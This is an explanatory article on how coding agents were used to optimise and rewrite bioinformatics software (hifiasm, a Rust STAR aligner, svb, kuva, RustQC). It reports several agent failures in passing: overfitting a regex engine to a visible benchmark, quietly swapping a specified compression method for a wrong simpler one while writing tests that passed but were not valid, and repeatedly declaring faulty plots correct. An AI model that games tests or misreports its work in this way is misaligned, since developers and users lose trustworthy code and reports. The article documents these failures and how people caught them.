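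Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* also describes overfitting. An agent spent a month speeding up a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. The agent had access to the benchmark suite, and the engine became "heavily overfit" to it. Performance on other tests became passable only after the agent learned that a held-out benchmark existed. Luu still sees no particular reason to use such an engine if it can't beat a well-tested one on held-out benchmarks.

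Shringarpure also kept held-out data. The agent tested its changes on a simulated dataset of 12 megabases (12 million DNA letters), small enough to reveal compilation errors, slowdowns and quality problems quickly. Shringarpure's setup then tested promising versions on a separate simulated dataset of 200 megabases, building the original and modified programs from clean source code and timing both. The last test used real reads from chromosome 20 of a person known as HG02723 in the Human Pangenome Project. Many versions that looked good on small datasets did not do well on larger ones.

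### A substitute for assembly quality

Shringarpure considered byte-identical output too strict a test for hifiasm and a full evaluation of assembly quality too complex. The project instead checked the order of reads in the assembly. A simulator records where in the genome each read came from, so a script can compare the order of reads in the finished assembly with their true order. The measure excluded reads that lie entirely inside longer ones.

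A modified version of hifiasm had to match the original's score on this measure to within 0.000000000001, and the project discarded any version that did not. That tolerance allows only for rounding. An optimisation that joined reads from distant parts of the genome, or dropped a stretch of reads, would probably have failed.

But the order of reads is weak evidence of whether the letters in the assembled sequence are correct. A version that corrected errors less thoroughly could put every read in the right place and still produce a sequence with more wrong letters. Depending on how the simulated genome was built, the score might also miss switches between the copies inherited from each parent, although keeping those copies apart is one of hifiasm's main purposes. The case study includes none of the measures researchers usually use to check these things separately: the base error rate, the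 completeness of known genes and the number of switches between parental copies.

The measure also doesn't work for the human reads, because nobody knows exactly where each one came from. Shringarpure instead compared the number of overlaps the two versions found. The totals differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, which Shringarpure takes as a sign that the two assemblies were almost identical.

That is probably right, but more overlaps may have changed than the difference in totals suggests. If the new version lost 1,043 overlaps and found 1,000 others, the totals would still differ by only 43. A single overlap can also matter a lot if it is the only link between two long stretches of sequence. Comparing the lists of overlaps and the finished assemblies would have shown how much changed and whether it mattered. Even the difference of 43 means the new version did not reproduce the original's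 overlaps exactly, and the case study does not explain why.

### Why the gain shrank on human reads

Several versions met the quality requirement. These are the results for the fastest:

| Dataset | Original | Optimised | Time saved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Mb simulated, held out | 816.9 s | 612.0 s | 204.9 s | 25.1% |
| Human chromosome 20, real reads | 734.8 s | 626.6 s | 108.2 s | 14.7% |

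The human figure is more useful to users because they assemble real genomes. If it held for a whole human genome, a run that takes 6 to 8 hours would be roughly 55 to 70 minutes shorter. But Shringarpure tested only one chromosome and reports a single time for each version, with no measure of how much times varied between runs.

Shringarpure treats the smaller gain as a reason to test on several kinds of data but doesn't trace its cause. The optimised functions may take up a smaller share of the running time on real reads. For example, cutting the time spent in those functions by a third would reduce total running time by 25% if they made up 75% of it, but by only 15% if they made up 45%. The fast paths may also apply less often, because real chromosomes contain many long, nearly identical repeats, which create more of the difficult comparisons that a shortcut for common cases can't handle.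 Profiling the new version on both datasets would show which explanation is correct.

The changes carried over to a larger simulated dataset and to real reads, so the drop doesn't look like the crude overfitting of the first attempts. The prompt and the profiling may still have steered the agent towards simulated data in a subtler way. The 31% figure for HI.SIM has not been tested comparably, because all its benchmarks used an artificial error model.

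### Where the faster code ended up

Li and colleagues list the hifiasm changes as a pull request into the project's development branch, but the link leads to Shringarpure's own copy of the repository, not the one hifiasm's developers maintain. AgentPedia (2026), a website with guides to coding agents, checked the public records on 30 July 2026, two days after the field report came out. The pull request was still an open draft in that copy, and the developers had not merged it. In OpenAI's web announcement, Li and colleagues name only MHCflurry and cyvcf2 as projects whose changes went into the original software.

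Heng Li, one of hifiasm's developers, is a co-author of the field report (the first author is Jeremy Li), so the project had a link to the people who could accept the change. They would have to review edits to the most heavily used parts of their program, and they could not tell from the read-order score alone whether the assembled sequence is as accurate as before. For HI.SIM, AgentPedia found a public commit (a recorded change) containing the optimisations.

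## Rewriting the STAR read aligner in Rust (rustar-aligner)

The rustar-aligner project replaced a whole program, whereas agents in the HI.SIM and hifiasm projects changed only the slow parts of one. The program, STAR, aligns RNA reads and has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++. Alexander Dobin originally wrote it. *Short RNA-seq read alignment with minimap2* (2025), a post on the blog of hifiasm's Heng Li, calls STAR "the de facto standard" for short RNA reads. But work on STAR seems to have stopped, and some people who depend on it wanted a version that new contributors could maintain. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute used Claude Code to write one in Rust, which the software community scverse has since adopted.

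### How STAR aligns a spliced read

A cell cuts segments called *introns* out of its RNA and joins the remaining pieces, called *exons*. Two exons meet at a *splice junction*, although thousands of letters may separate them in the genome.

Take a genome of 24 letters, with an intron between two exons:

- exon 1: CCTGAC (positions 1 to 6)
- intron: GTAAGTTTTCAG (positions 7 to 18)
- exon 2: ATCGGA (positions 19 to 24)

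The finished RNA is CCTGACATCGGA, and the sequencing machine reads TGACATCG from it. STAR looks for the longest stretch from the start of the read that occurs somewhere in the genome. TGAC occurs at position 3, but TGACA occurs nowhere, so TGAC becomes the first *seed*. STAR then starts again at the next letter and finds ATCG at position 19.

Next, STAR groups seeds that lie near each other, joins them and scores the result. Matching letters add points, and mismatches and most gaps cost points. The gap here starts with GT and ends with AG, as most introns do. A gap without a recognised start and end costs 8 points by default. The joined alignment matches all eight letters of the read, while an unbroken alignment from position 3 would match only five. STAR writes the result as 4M12N4M, which means four letters aligned, 12 skipped and four aligned. This notation is a *CIGAR string*. (With its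 default settings, STAR would treat a gap of only 12 letters as a deletion, but real introns are much longer.)

To find seeds quickly, STAR uses a *suffix array*, a list of all positions in the genome, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For exon 2 on its own, the list would look like this:

| Row | Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 1 | ATCGGA |
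| 3 | 3 | CGGA |
| 4 | 5 | GA |
| 5 | 4 | GGA |
| 6 | 2 | TCGGA |

STAR can check the middle of the list, see whether the sequence it is searching for comes earlier or later alphabetically, and ignore the other half. Repeating this about 32 times is enough to search three billion positions. Identical sequences are in neighbouring rows, so STAR also finds every other place where a seed matches.

### Why the output had to match closely

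Other programs read STAR's output and rely on its conventions. For example, STAR gives a read a mapping quality of 255 if it maps to one place in the genome, 3 if it maps to two and 0 if it maps to five or more. Several other aligners use 60 as their highest value. A script that keeps only reads with a quality of 255 would discard every read from such an aligner, perhaps without an error message.

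Small differences can also distort the results of a long study. If a laboratory changed aligners halfway through, a gene might seem more active in later patients only because the new program placed its reads differently.

STAR is the default aligner in nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline for RNA data that the nf-core community maintains. Ferguson's group therefore decided that the Rust version had to reproduce STAR's results, not just come close, before anyone tried to improve on them.

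### Why the agent got stuck at 90%

The group chose the architecture, the libraries and the testing method, and the agent wrote and revised the code. The group decided against c2rust, which converts C to Rust automatically, because they wanted code that people could maintain. Standing instructions in rustar-aligner's *CLAUDE.md* file barred the agent from committing changes to the repository, so a person had to review and test its work first.

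According to Ecosyste.ms' *rustar-aligner* (2026), the repository dates from 6 February 2026. The agent reached about 90% agreement with STAR and then stopped making progress. Several bugs affected the same reads, and fixing any one of them lowered the agreement. The agent took the drop as a sign that the fix was wrong and reverted it.

This can happen when two errors cancel out. Suppose STAR keeps alignments that score at least 98, while the new program scores every alignment 2 points too high and also sets its threshold 2 points too high, at 100. An alignment that should score 98 gets 100 and correctly passes. If the agent corrects only the score, the program rejects that alignment and agreement with STAR falls. The agent sees no benefit until it also corrects the threshold.

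### Tracing single reads through both programs

Ferguson's group got past 90% by letting the agent edit STAR as well as the Rust code. The agent added debug output to STAR and followed individual reads through both until it found the step where the two programs diverged. It could then fix the bugs one at a time.

The group also changed how the agent judged a fix. One standing instruction is "Never backtrack on changes that make the method closer to STAR's logic". If agreement fell after such a change, the agent had to look for something else that STAR did differently.

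rustar-aligner's *Phase 17*, a set of development notes from April and May 2026, contains a good example. Yeast has many nearly identical copies of its ribosomal RNA genes, about 9,100 letters apart. One pair of reads fitted inside a single copy with a score of 198. It also fitted with one read in each of two neighbouring copies, which scored 197 because STAR deducts slightly more for a longer span. The Rust version required 198 and rejected the second placement. A trace showed that STAR had kept it, because STAR accepts placements within one point of the best.

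A later filter in the Rust version had a related bug. It compared every placement with the minimum score, while STAR compares only the best one. Fixing only one of the bugs would not have helped this pair, because the other would still have removed the placement. The agent fixed both, which eliminated the last four cases in which the Rust version reported too high a mapping quality.

Other bugs were harder to see. In several places the agent wrote `>=` where STAR has `>`. For example, a program might compare candidate alignments one by one and replace the current best only when a new one scores higher. With `>=`, a candidate with an equal score would also replace it. The two versions give the same answer for most reads, and when they differ, the output still looks normal.

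The agent also copied logic that STAR never uses for short reads. This code sits between #ifdef markers, and the compiler includes it only when building the long-read version. Tracing largely solved this problem. If the agent edited one of these blocks and STAR's output stayed the same, that showed the block wasn't being used.

A drop in agreement is acceptable only if the change that causes it really follows STAR. In mid-April, the agent made the program search for seeds in each read of a pair separately, although STAR joins the two reads and searches the combined sequence. This rescued a read the program had missed, but it left 248 pairs with only one read aligned and aligned about 366 pairs too many. The project returned to a combined search five days later. Ferguson's group says agents tend to break a tightly connected algorithm into separate pieces and then can't recover its accuracy,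 and this looks like an example.

Closer study also changed the explanation of one difference. In March, the README of ruSTAR, as the project was then called, listed a read that STAR had aligned with an intron of 607,000 letters. It called this STAR's mistake and the Rust version's shorter alignment correct. STAR's alignment probably was wrong, since yeast introns are usually a few hundred letters long, but the Rust version had avoided it by accident. STAR treats a maximum intron length of 0 as no limit, while the agent's code had treated it as a limit of 589,824 letters. The Rust version now reproduces STAR's long intron.

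### The comparison with STAR

The group measured parity on 10,000 yeast RNA reads of 150 letters each, and on 10,000 read pairs from the same sequencing run. Both programs used the same index and settings. An alignment counted as a match if the programs agreed on these fields:

- the position in the genome
- the CIGAR string
- the mapping quality
- the NH tag, which gives the number of places the read fits
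- for pairs, the proper-pair flag, which marks whether the two reads lie in a plausible arrangement

Li and colleagues report 99.815% agreement for single reads and 99.883% for pairs, in both cases after leaving out ties. A tie is a read that fits several places equally well and for which the programs chose different places as the main one. The numbers behind these percentages come from scverse's *STAR compatibility*, a page in the project's documentation, and from the instruction file:

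| | Single reads | Reads in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignments compared | 8,926 | 16,781 |
| Left out as ties | 299 | 475 |
| Remaining | 8,627 | 16,306 |
| Match STAR | 8,611 | 16,284 |
| Differ from STAR | 16 | 22 |
| Agreement if ties count as differences | 96.5% | 97.0% |

Only 8,926 single reads appear because the programs found no usable position for the rest, and they agreed on which reads those were. In the paired test, however, each program aligned one read that the other did not.

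The published agreement for pairs, 99.883%, doesn't match the published counts. Dividing 16,284 by 16,306 gives 99.865%, which the compatibility page lists for an earlier stage of development. At 99.883%, there would be about 19 differences instead of 22. The project probably updated the percentage but not the counts.

Leaving out ties is reasonable if neither choice is better, but the method for identifying ties in read pairs was lenient. It treated a difference as a tie if both programs gave the same mapping quality and the same number of places. The programs could each find two places for a read and disagree about one of them, and the difference would still count as a tie.

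The number of ties also depended on the project's choices. ruSTAR's *Merge branch 'main' into add-ci-cd-workflows*, a change recorded in April, lists 127 ties among the single reads and a raw agreement of 98.5%. The ties rose to 299 after the project began to choose among equal placements with a random-number generator that differs from STAR's.

Li and colleagues treat STAR's choice between equally good placements as random, which would mean no rewrite could be expected to match it. But according to scverse's *Migrating from STAR*, which describes a later version of rustar-aligner, STAR uses no random numbers for this choice by default, and the Rust version now makes the same choice. If the page is right, most of the differences on ties were avoidable, and the raw agreement should now be well above 96.5%. The page still gives the old results, so no new figure confirms this.

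The remaining differences may be harmless. In one single-end read, both programs find the same extra letter in a run of identical letters but record it eight positions apart. The compatibility page doesn't explain the other 15 single-end differences. For read pairs, it lists four alignments that score higher in the Rust version than in STAR. In one, the Rust version found a location with no mismatches, while STAR used one with six.

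Many users care mainly about the number of reads on each gene, and the two programs' counts agreed almost perfectly. In an April test on the single reads, both programs assigned 7,568 reads to genes when they ignored read direction, and their counts matched for every gene.

### What 10,000 yeast reads can show

A sample of 10,000 reads can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of reads, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. So if a test finds no mismatch of some kind, the true rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a fault would affect about 56,000 of the 186 million reads in the RustQC project's human sample.

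The 16 single reads that differed are 0.185% of those compared. At that rate, about 344,000 reads in the human sample would differ, though 16 is such a small count that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 200,000 and 560,000. These reads would hardly change a result if they were spread thinly over 20,000 genes, but if they all came from a few genes, they could badly distort the results for those genes.

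These calculations assume that the test reads are a fair sample of the reads users will have, but the project also used those 10,000 reads for development. The agent studied the reads that the two programs aligned differently and fixed the causes, so agreement on other yeast reads may be lower. For one read pair from the ribosomal genes, for instance, STAR found nine placements and the Rust version found only three, because its search stopped after 10,000 steps. A late fix raised the limit to 100,000, but a more complicated repeat in another genome could exceed that too. Held-out reads, which the hifiasm project used, would have given a better estimate.

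Human reads also cross splice junctions far more often than yeast reads do. Human genes typically have several introns, and many of their exons are about as long as a 150-letter read. Most yeast genes have no introns. Only 2.2% of the test reads crossed a junction, and in the March test STAR found just 72 junctions in total. The yeast test therefore checked the most distinctive part of STAR on only about 200 reads. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate for such reads could be as high as 1.5%.

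The human genome is also about 250 times as long as yeast's and contains many more repeats. Some of these are copies of genes that have lost their introns, so a read may fit the real gene with a gap and the copy without one. Mistakes in scoring gaps would therefore be more likely to show up in human data. The instruction file lists human chromosome 22 and then the full human genome as later stages of testing, but the documentation gives parity figures only for yeast.

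### Faults that appeared only in a pipeline

The group also ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, where other programs had to use its output. This exposed more faults, and Li and colleagues describe three of them.

The first was in the counts of unaligned reads. STAR sorts these reads by why they failed to align, for example because the matching part was too short, and the Rust version put some in the wrong category. Laboratories use these counts to work out what went wrong with a sample.

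Another bug affected the quality score of each letter. Text files store each score as the character whose code is the score plus 33, while BAM files store the score itself. The Rust version added 33 in BAM files too, so a score of 35 became 68 and the average quality of a sample appeared to double.

The third fault was in a file used to estimate gene activity. Besides the normal BAM file, STAR can write a second one that gives positions in the RNA transcripts instead of the genome. The program Salmon uses this file to estimate how much of each transcript a sample contains. The Rust version's file lacked the fields that link a read to its partner. Salmon could still produce estimates, but they were worse.

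The comparison with STAR could not have revealed any of these faults, because it did not cover the log file, the quality scores or the transcript file. The project's home page, scverse's *rustar-aligner*, describes the 16,284 matching alignments as "byte-for-byte identical", but a comparison of five fields cannot support that claim.

The project's 396 automated tests had not caught the faults either. Some are basic. Eight use an artificial 20,000-letter genome with one intron, and one of those eight only checks that a certain mode runs without an error.

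### The index, speed and missing features

The Rust version matches STAR most closely in the genome index. For yeast, its suffix array is byte-identical to STAR's, so a laboratory can use an index built by either program with the other and switch back to STAR if something goes wrong.

Li and colleagues describe this suffix array as having 10,862 entries, which can't be right. A suffix array needs an entry for every position in the genome, and the yeast genome has about 12 million. STAR indexes both strands of the DNA, which makes about 24 million entries. According to the compatibility page, 10,862 is the number of entries that differed between the two programs before a fix in May. The programs ordered entries with equal text differently, and the differences disappeared after the agent adopted STAR's rule.

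The project has since switched to caps-sa for building the index. Docs.rs' *Crate caps_sa* describes it as a Rust version of a 2023 method that sorts the positions in parallel. Its memory use grows with the length of the genome text instead of the size of the much larger finished array. For a human index covering both strands, this cuts memory use to a third, and the index is still byte-identical. The build is also considerably faster, though Li and colleagues don't say by how much. Users benefit only when they build an index, normally once for each genome.

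Alignment itself is no faster so far. scverse's *Performance* describes speed on one processor core as comparable to STAR's for yeast, and memory use as similar. It gives no measurements, and tests on human data are still in preparation.

The largest missing feature is STARsolo, the part of STAR that measures gene activity in individual cells, so laboratories that use it can't switch yet. Some less common settings are also missing, but rustar-aligner stops with an error if a user asks for one, which is safer than ignoring the setting.

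scverse's *Installation* offers version 0.1.0 through Rust's package registry and as ready-to-run Docker images. Matching STAR was the goal only up to the first release. According to scverse's *Contributing*, later versions may add features and depart from STAR's behaviour, and the group will then need other evidence that a changed result is correct.

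## Building new libraries (svb and kuva)

James Ferguson, who wrote the Rust version of STAR, also used Claude Code to build two new Rust libraries. Svb compresses the electrical signal from nanopore sequencers, and kuva draws scientific plots. Svb has to read and write existing file formats, so Ferguson could check most of its output against other programs. He couldn't check kuva's plots this way, because two good plots of the same data can look quite different.

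### How svb compresses a signal

A nanopore sequencer passes a DNA or RNA molecule through a protein pore and measures how the electric current changes. Software then converts this signal into letters, a step called *basecalling*. Laboratories often keep the signal because later basecalling software may get a better sequence from it. In *A new compression strategy to reduce the size of nanopore sequencing data* (2025), Deveson puts the compressed signal for one human genome at about 1.7 tebibytes (1.9 terabytes), roughly ten times the size of the finished reads.

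Oxford Nanopore Technologies, which makes the sequencers, stores the signal in POD5 files with a compression method called VBZ. The documentation for Ferguson's POD5 reader, *pod5lib 0.1.0*, lists four stages in VBZ: delta coding, zigzag coding, StreamVByte and the general-purpose compressor zstd. Svb handles the first three.

*Delta coding* replaces each value with its difference from the one before. The current usually changes little between measurements, so most differences are small. *Zigzag coding* then removes the minus signs. It doubles positive numbers, and it doubles a negative number's absolute value and subtracts one, so −2 becomes 3. Without this stage, −2 would take two bytes, because its 16-bit pattern is the same as that of 65,534. Finally, *StreamVByte* stores each resulting number below 256 in one byte and the rest in two.

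| Signal value | Difference | Zigzag code | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 103 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 101 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 106 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 406 | 300 | 600 | 2 |

The first four values each fit in one byte even without delta coding. But Oxford Nanopore's PromethION sequencers record 11 bits per measurement, which allows 2,048 different values, and a byte can hold only 256. Many raw values therefore need two bytes, while most differences need one.

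The decoder also has to find where each number ends. An older format, VByte, reserves one bit in every byte to mark whether the number continues, so the decoder must check every byte. StreamVByte keeps the lengths in a separate list. The 16-bit version uses one bit per number, with 0 for one byte and 1 for two, so the lengths of the five numbers in the table are stored as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. With the list padded to a full byte, the numbers and their lengths take up seven bytes instead of ten.

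Lemire, Kurz and Rupp introduced this layout in *Stream VByte* (2017) because it suits SIMD instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. The decoder reads a byte of lengths, looks up the matching pattern in a table of 256, and moves a group of numbers into place with a single instruction. Lemire and colleagues found that decoding highly compressible data this way was faster than copying the uncompressed numbers with memcpy, because the processor had fewer bytes to read.

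### Using the waiting time

To recover the signal, a decoder reverses the stages. It can easily unpack the bytes and undo the zigzag coding in parallel, since no number depends on its neighbours. Undoing the delta coding in parallel is harder because each number depends on the previous one. The decoder adds 3 to 100 to get 103, then uses 103 to get 101, and 101 to get 106.

SIMD instructions can shorten this work within a group. Take the differences 100, 3, −2, 5:

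1. Shift the list one place to the right, which gives 0, 100, 3, −2, and add it to the original. The result is 100, 103, 1, 3.
2. Shift that result two places, which gives 0, 0, 100, 103, and add again. The result is 100, 103, 101, 106.

Two additions on whole groups replace three separate ones, and larger groups save more. But the decoder can't finish the next group until it has this one's final value, 106. This dependence between groups is called the *carry chain*, and it leaves parts of the processor idle until a result is ready.

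Ferguson's *fused* decoder uses that time to unpack the bytes of other groups and undo their zigzag coding. It also does all three steps in one pass, whereas the usual method writes each step's full result to memory and reads it back for the next. Ferguson found that unpacking and undoing the zigzag coding together take about as long as the carry chain, so they fit almost entirely into the gaps.

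The speeds of the separate steps in Ferguson's documentation, *svb 0.3.0*, support this. On a laptop processor, unpacking runs at 4.51 gigabytes per second, undoing the zigzag coding at 14.83 and undoing the delta coding at 3.75, so a gigabyte takes 0.22, 0.07 and 0.27 seconds respectively. Unpacking and undoing the zigzag coding together take 0.29 seconds, about as long as undoing the delta coding.

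The carry chain limits the speed of even a perfect fused decoder, so Ferguson also changed how the data are stored. The method, called VBZ2, splits the signal into two chains that a decoder can process independently. For example, it could store 10,000 values as two runs of 5,000, each with its own starting value. While the processor waits for a result in one chain, it works on the other. A version with more chains, VBZK, can spread them over several processor cores. The extra starting values add very little to the file size. Existing POD5 files can benefit from the fused decoder, but they lack these values and would need re-encoding for VBZ2.

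Both ideas behind the multi-chain method have precedents in search-engine research, although Li and colleagues call the method a novel extension that breaks a limit "normally treated as fixed". In *SIMD Compression and the Intersection of Sorted Integers* (2014), Lemire, Boytsov and Kurz combined unpacking with undoing the delta coding in one pass, which nearly doubled the speed in some cases. They also described taking differences between values four places apart, which creates four interleaved chains but makes the differences larger and adds about two bits per number. Ferguson's contribution seems to be applying these ideas to nanopore signal, with the zigzag step included and almost no loss of compression.

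### How much faster svb is

In the headline comparison, svb is 1.7 to 2.9 times as fast as streamvbyte64, the most widely used Rust library for StreamVByte, on plain 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Streamvbyte64 has no 16-bit version, so the comparison doesn't measure how much faster a program would read nanopore files.

The VBZ figures are more relevant to nanopore users. Li and colleagues give results from one of GitHub's automated test machines, and the library's documentation gives results from the laptop processor:

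| Decoder | GitHub machine | Laptop processor |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate passes | about 2.42 GB/s | 1.88 GB/s |
| Fused, one chain | 3.68 GB/s | 2.77 GB/s |
| Fused, two chains | 5.62 GB/s | 3.00 GB/s |

Fusing the steps increased speed by about the same factor on both machines, 1.52 and 1.47, but adding the second chain increased it by 53% on the GitHub machine and only 8% on the laptop. In the GitHub test, the one-chain decoder reached 99% of the speed of the delta step alone, and the two-chain decoder was well above that speed. On the laptop, even two chains stayed below the delta step's 3.75 gigabytes per second, so the limit held there. The two sets of results may come from different versions of svb as well as different processors, and neither source explains the gap.

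Deveson's compression ratios imply that the signal of one human genome expands to roughly 4.3 terabytes. At the speeds listed on GitHub, one processor core would need about 30 minutes to decode it in three passes, 19 minutes with the fused decoder and 13 minutes with two chains. Reading the file from disk and undoing the zstd compression take extra time that svb doesn't reduce.

Svb also supports ex-zd, the newer compression method that Deveson describes. *svb 0.3.0* lists svb's version as 2.6 to 5.1 times as fast as the existing C code on real nanopore reads. This comparison is the most useful one for a laboratory because it uses real signal and a program that researchers already have.

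### Wrong methods and tests that passed

The agent's main strength was speed. SIMD code is slow to write by hand, and each family of processors has its own instructions. With the agent, Ferguson could try an idea and measure its performance in about an hour. Most of the ideas performed poorly, but each failure took little time. Once a version worked with AVX2, a set of instructions for Intel and AMD processors, the agent easily translated it for older processors and for ARM chips.

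The agent was less useful for deciding what to try. It maintained that the decoder had already reached its maximum speed. That was nearly true of the delta step alone, as the 99% figure confirms, but not of the three steps together or of a format with more than one chain. Ferguson found the fused design by trial and error, with the agent writing and timing the candidates.

The agent also repeatedly replaced the method Ferguson had specified with a simpler one that was wrong. It wrote tests for this code that passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught the errors by reading the code at every iteration.

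Li and colleagues don't describe the individual tests, but a *round-trip test*, a common kind of compression test, shows how this can happen. It compresses some numbers, decompresses them and checks that they come back unchanged. Suppose the agent leaves zigzag coding out of both compression and decompression. The difference 3 is stored as 3 and read back as 3, so the test passes because the two halves of the new code agree with each other. Any other program would decode the stored 3 as a zigzag code and get −2.

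Svb's automated tests therefore also compress data with svb and decompress it with streamvbyte64, and vice versa. This would expose a missing stage or a wrong byte order in one library. Since streamvbyte64 can't check the 16-bit codes, Ferguson tests VBZ on real Oxford Nanopore data through pod5lib. For ex-zd and another method used in BLOW5, an alternative file format for nanopore signal, the tests require a byte-for-byte match with the established C library. Separate tests feed random, damaged input to every decoder, which must return an error instead of crashing.

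These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the agent's own tests, but a simplified method could still pass them and fail on a rare large jump in the signal. Someone reading the code could notice the missing case without an example of it, but only if they knew the algorithm well. Ferguson knew it well and still had to check every iteration.

Surprisingly, the agent handled the new fused and multi-chain methods well once Ferguson had specified them. Most of the trouble was in the standard parts, which already had published descriptions and working code.

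### Plots without a reference

Kuva lets Rust programs and command-line users draw plots without installing Python or R. It draws scatter and box plots, as well as specialised figures such as Manhattan plots, which show how strongly each position in the genome is associated with a disease. Ferguson designed the library and wrote the first 11 plot types by hand. The agent then followed those examples to write more, along with their documentation, tests and command-line options. An early version of the project page, *kuva*, lists 25 types, and *kuva 0.4.0* lists 60. Li and colleagues report more than 60.

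The established plotting libraries can't serve as a reference implementation for kuva the way STAR did for rustar-aligner. They use different fonts, margins and axis marks, so even a correct kuva plot would differ from theirs almost everywhere. Comparing the image files therefore wouldn't distinguish errors in the plot from differences in style.

Automated tests can still check the coordinates. If a horizontal axis runs from 0 to 10 across 500 pixels, a point with the value 3 belongs 150 pixels from the left. Kuva's main output format, SVG, stores shapes as text with coordinates, so a test can look up where the point is. Vertical positions are easier to get wrong because SVG counts them from the top. On a vertical axis of the same length, the value 3 belongs 350 pixels down, and code that puts it at 150 turns the plot upside down.

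Readability is harder to test. Two labels can be at the right coordinates and still overlap. Ferguson reports that the agent regularly declared a plot correct when it had overlapping labels, a wrong axis, or a flipped or rotated element, so Ferguson stopped relying on the agent's opinion. Every test in kuva's main suite now produces a plot, more than 900 so far, and Ferguson looks at all of them before a release.

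At five seconds each, looking at 900 plots takes 75 minutes. That is manageable for one release, but the time grows with every new plot type, and a person can overlook a small change after several hundred images. Software could do some of the checking by calculating the rectangle around each label and reporting overlaps, or by comparing each plot with a version Ferguson had already approved and showing only those that changed. The case study doesn't mention either method. A person would still need to judge each new plot type the first time.

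### Could newer models inspect the plots?

Ferguson concludes that no model can currently judge whether a plot is readable, but the project used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The case study also doesn't specify whether the agent looked at the finished images or only at the code and SVG text. If it had only the text, it had to work out every overlap from coordinates, and its failures would be weak evidence of how well it understands images.

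The kuva results therefore can't show whether the models of late 2026 could do the inspection. Ferguson's checks would make a good test if the faulty plots still exist or the old code can recreate them. A newer model could examine a mix of faulty and corrected plots without being told which were which. The number of faults it missed would matter more than its overall accuracy, because a model that approved every plot would be 95% accurate if only one plot in 20 was faulty.

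## Merging fifteen quality-control tools into one (RustQC)

Philip Ewels of Seqera used coding agents to combine the fifteen tools that check aligned reads in the nf-core/rnaseq pipeline into a single Rust program, RustQC. Unlike Kuva, RustQC had existing tools as references to match. On a large human sample, the original tools take 15 hours and 34 minutes when run one after another. RustQC takes 14 minutes and 54 seconds, making it more than 60 times as fast. Most users of the pipeline would see a smaller gain, because more than half of the 15 hours comes from a tool that is switched off by default.

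### What the fifteen tools compute

After alignment, a laboratory needs to know whether a sample is good enough to use. Each tool in this stage of the pipeline answers part of that question:

| Tool | What it reports |
|---|---|
| samtools (three commands) | Totals for the whole file and for each chromosome, such as the number of aligned reads |
| featureCounts | The number of reads on each gene and each class of gene |
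| dupRadar | The share of duplicate reads at each level of gene activity |
| preseq | How many new molecules further sequencing would find |
| Qualimap | How evenly reads cover genes from one end to the other |
| RSeQC (eight modules) | Several measures, including splice junctions, the distance between paired reads and RNA damage |

Laboratories copy genetic material before sequencing it, and if they start with too little, many reads come from copies of the same molecule. Very active genes also produce many identical reads, but these are harmless. DupRadar therefore compares the share of duplicate reads with each gene's activity. A high share among genes with low activity suggests that the laboratory started with too little material.

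The slowest tool is RSeQC's TIN module, named after the transcript integrity number it computes. RNA breaks down easily, and damaged RNA often leaves parts of a gene with few reads. According to RustQC's *TIN & Gene Body Coverage Outputs*, a score of 100 means perfectly even coverage. The module samples *k* positions along a transcript and works out the share *p* of the coverage at each one. It then calculates the entropy *H*, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

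H = −Σ p ln p  
TIN = 100 × e^H / k

If four positions each have a quarter of the coverage, e^H is 4 and the score is 100. If two of them each have half the coverage and the other two have none, e^H is 2 and the score is 50.

A program called MultiQC collects the results of all the tools into one report. It recognises their output files by name and content, so a replacement has to reproduce the format as well as the numbers.

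### Why the stage is slow

The fifteen tools come from different developers and run independently, so each one opens the same BAM file, decompresses it and goes through the reads from the beginning. DupRadar alone runs featureCounts four times, once for each combination of including or excluding duplicates and reads that align to several places in the genome. Li and colleagues report that a 10-gigabyte BAM file causes nearly 2.5 terabytes of disk traffic in total.

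Reading 10 gigabytes fifteen times would account for only 150 gigabytes of that. Most of the rest probably comes from intermediate files and from copying data into a separate working directory for each tool. With RustQC, the traffic falls to 0.1 terabytes.

Long jobs are also more likely to be interrupted in the cloud. Many laboratories rent *spot instances*, cheap machines that the provider can take back at any time. Ewels notes that a TIN job can run for eight hours, lose its machine and have to start again. If there were a 5% chance of losing the machine each hour, a job of 9 hours and 45 minutes would finish without interruption only 61% of the time, compared with almost 99% for a 15-minute job.

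### One pass over the reads

RustQC decompresses the BAM file once and passes each read to all the analyses. For example, when it reaches a read on a gene, it adds one to the total of aligned reads and one to that gene's count, updates the coverage for TIN, and records the distance to the read's partner. After the last read, RustQC writes each analysis's results in the format of the original tool.

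RustQC also avoids a sorting step, because it can read the aligned BAM file in its original order, by position in the genome. Qualimap needs the file sorted by read name, so that the two reads of a pair are next to each other, and the pipeline spends over 12 minutes re-sorting it just for Qualimap.

Finally, RustQC processes several chromosomes at once. This works because most of the statistics are counts, which it can keep separately for each chromosome and add together at the end. It saves less time if a few chromosomes hold most of the reads, because the other processor cores finish early and sit idle.

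Seqera's *Benchmark Details* lists the time for each step, which gives an idea of how much each change matters. The samtools command flagstat reads the whole file in 3 minutes and 5 seconds. Fifteen passes at that speed would take 46 minutes, about 5% of the 15 hours and 34 minutes. The other tools may decompress the file more slowly, so the true share could be higher. The sorting step accounts for just over 1%. RustQC kept an average of 1.74 processor cores busy, so parallel work probably made it less than twice as fast.

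Most of the gain must therefore come from more efficient calculations. Many of the original tools are written in R or Python, which run much more slowly than compiled languages. RSeQC's bam_stat, a Python module, takes 12 minutes and 11 seconds to compute totals similar to flagstat's, about four times as long as flagstat takes. The single pass still explains much of the fall in disk traffic, and it means the pipeline doesn't have to start and manage fifteen separate programs.

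### A weekend for the beta, a month for parity

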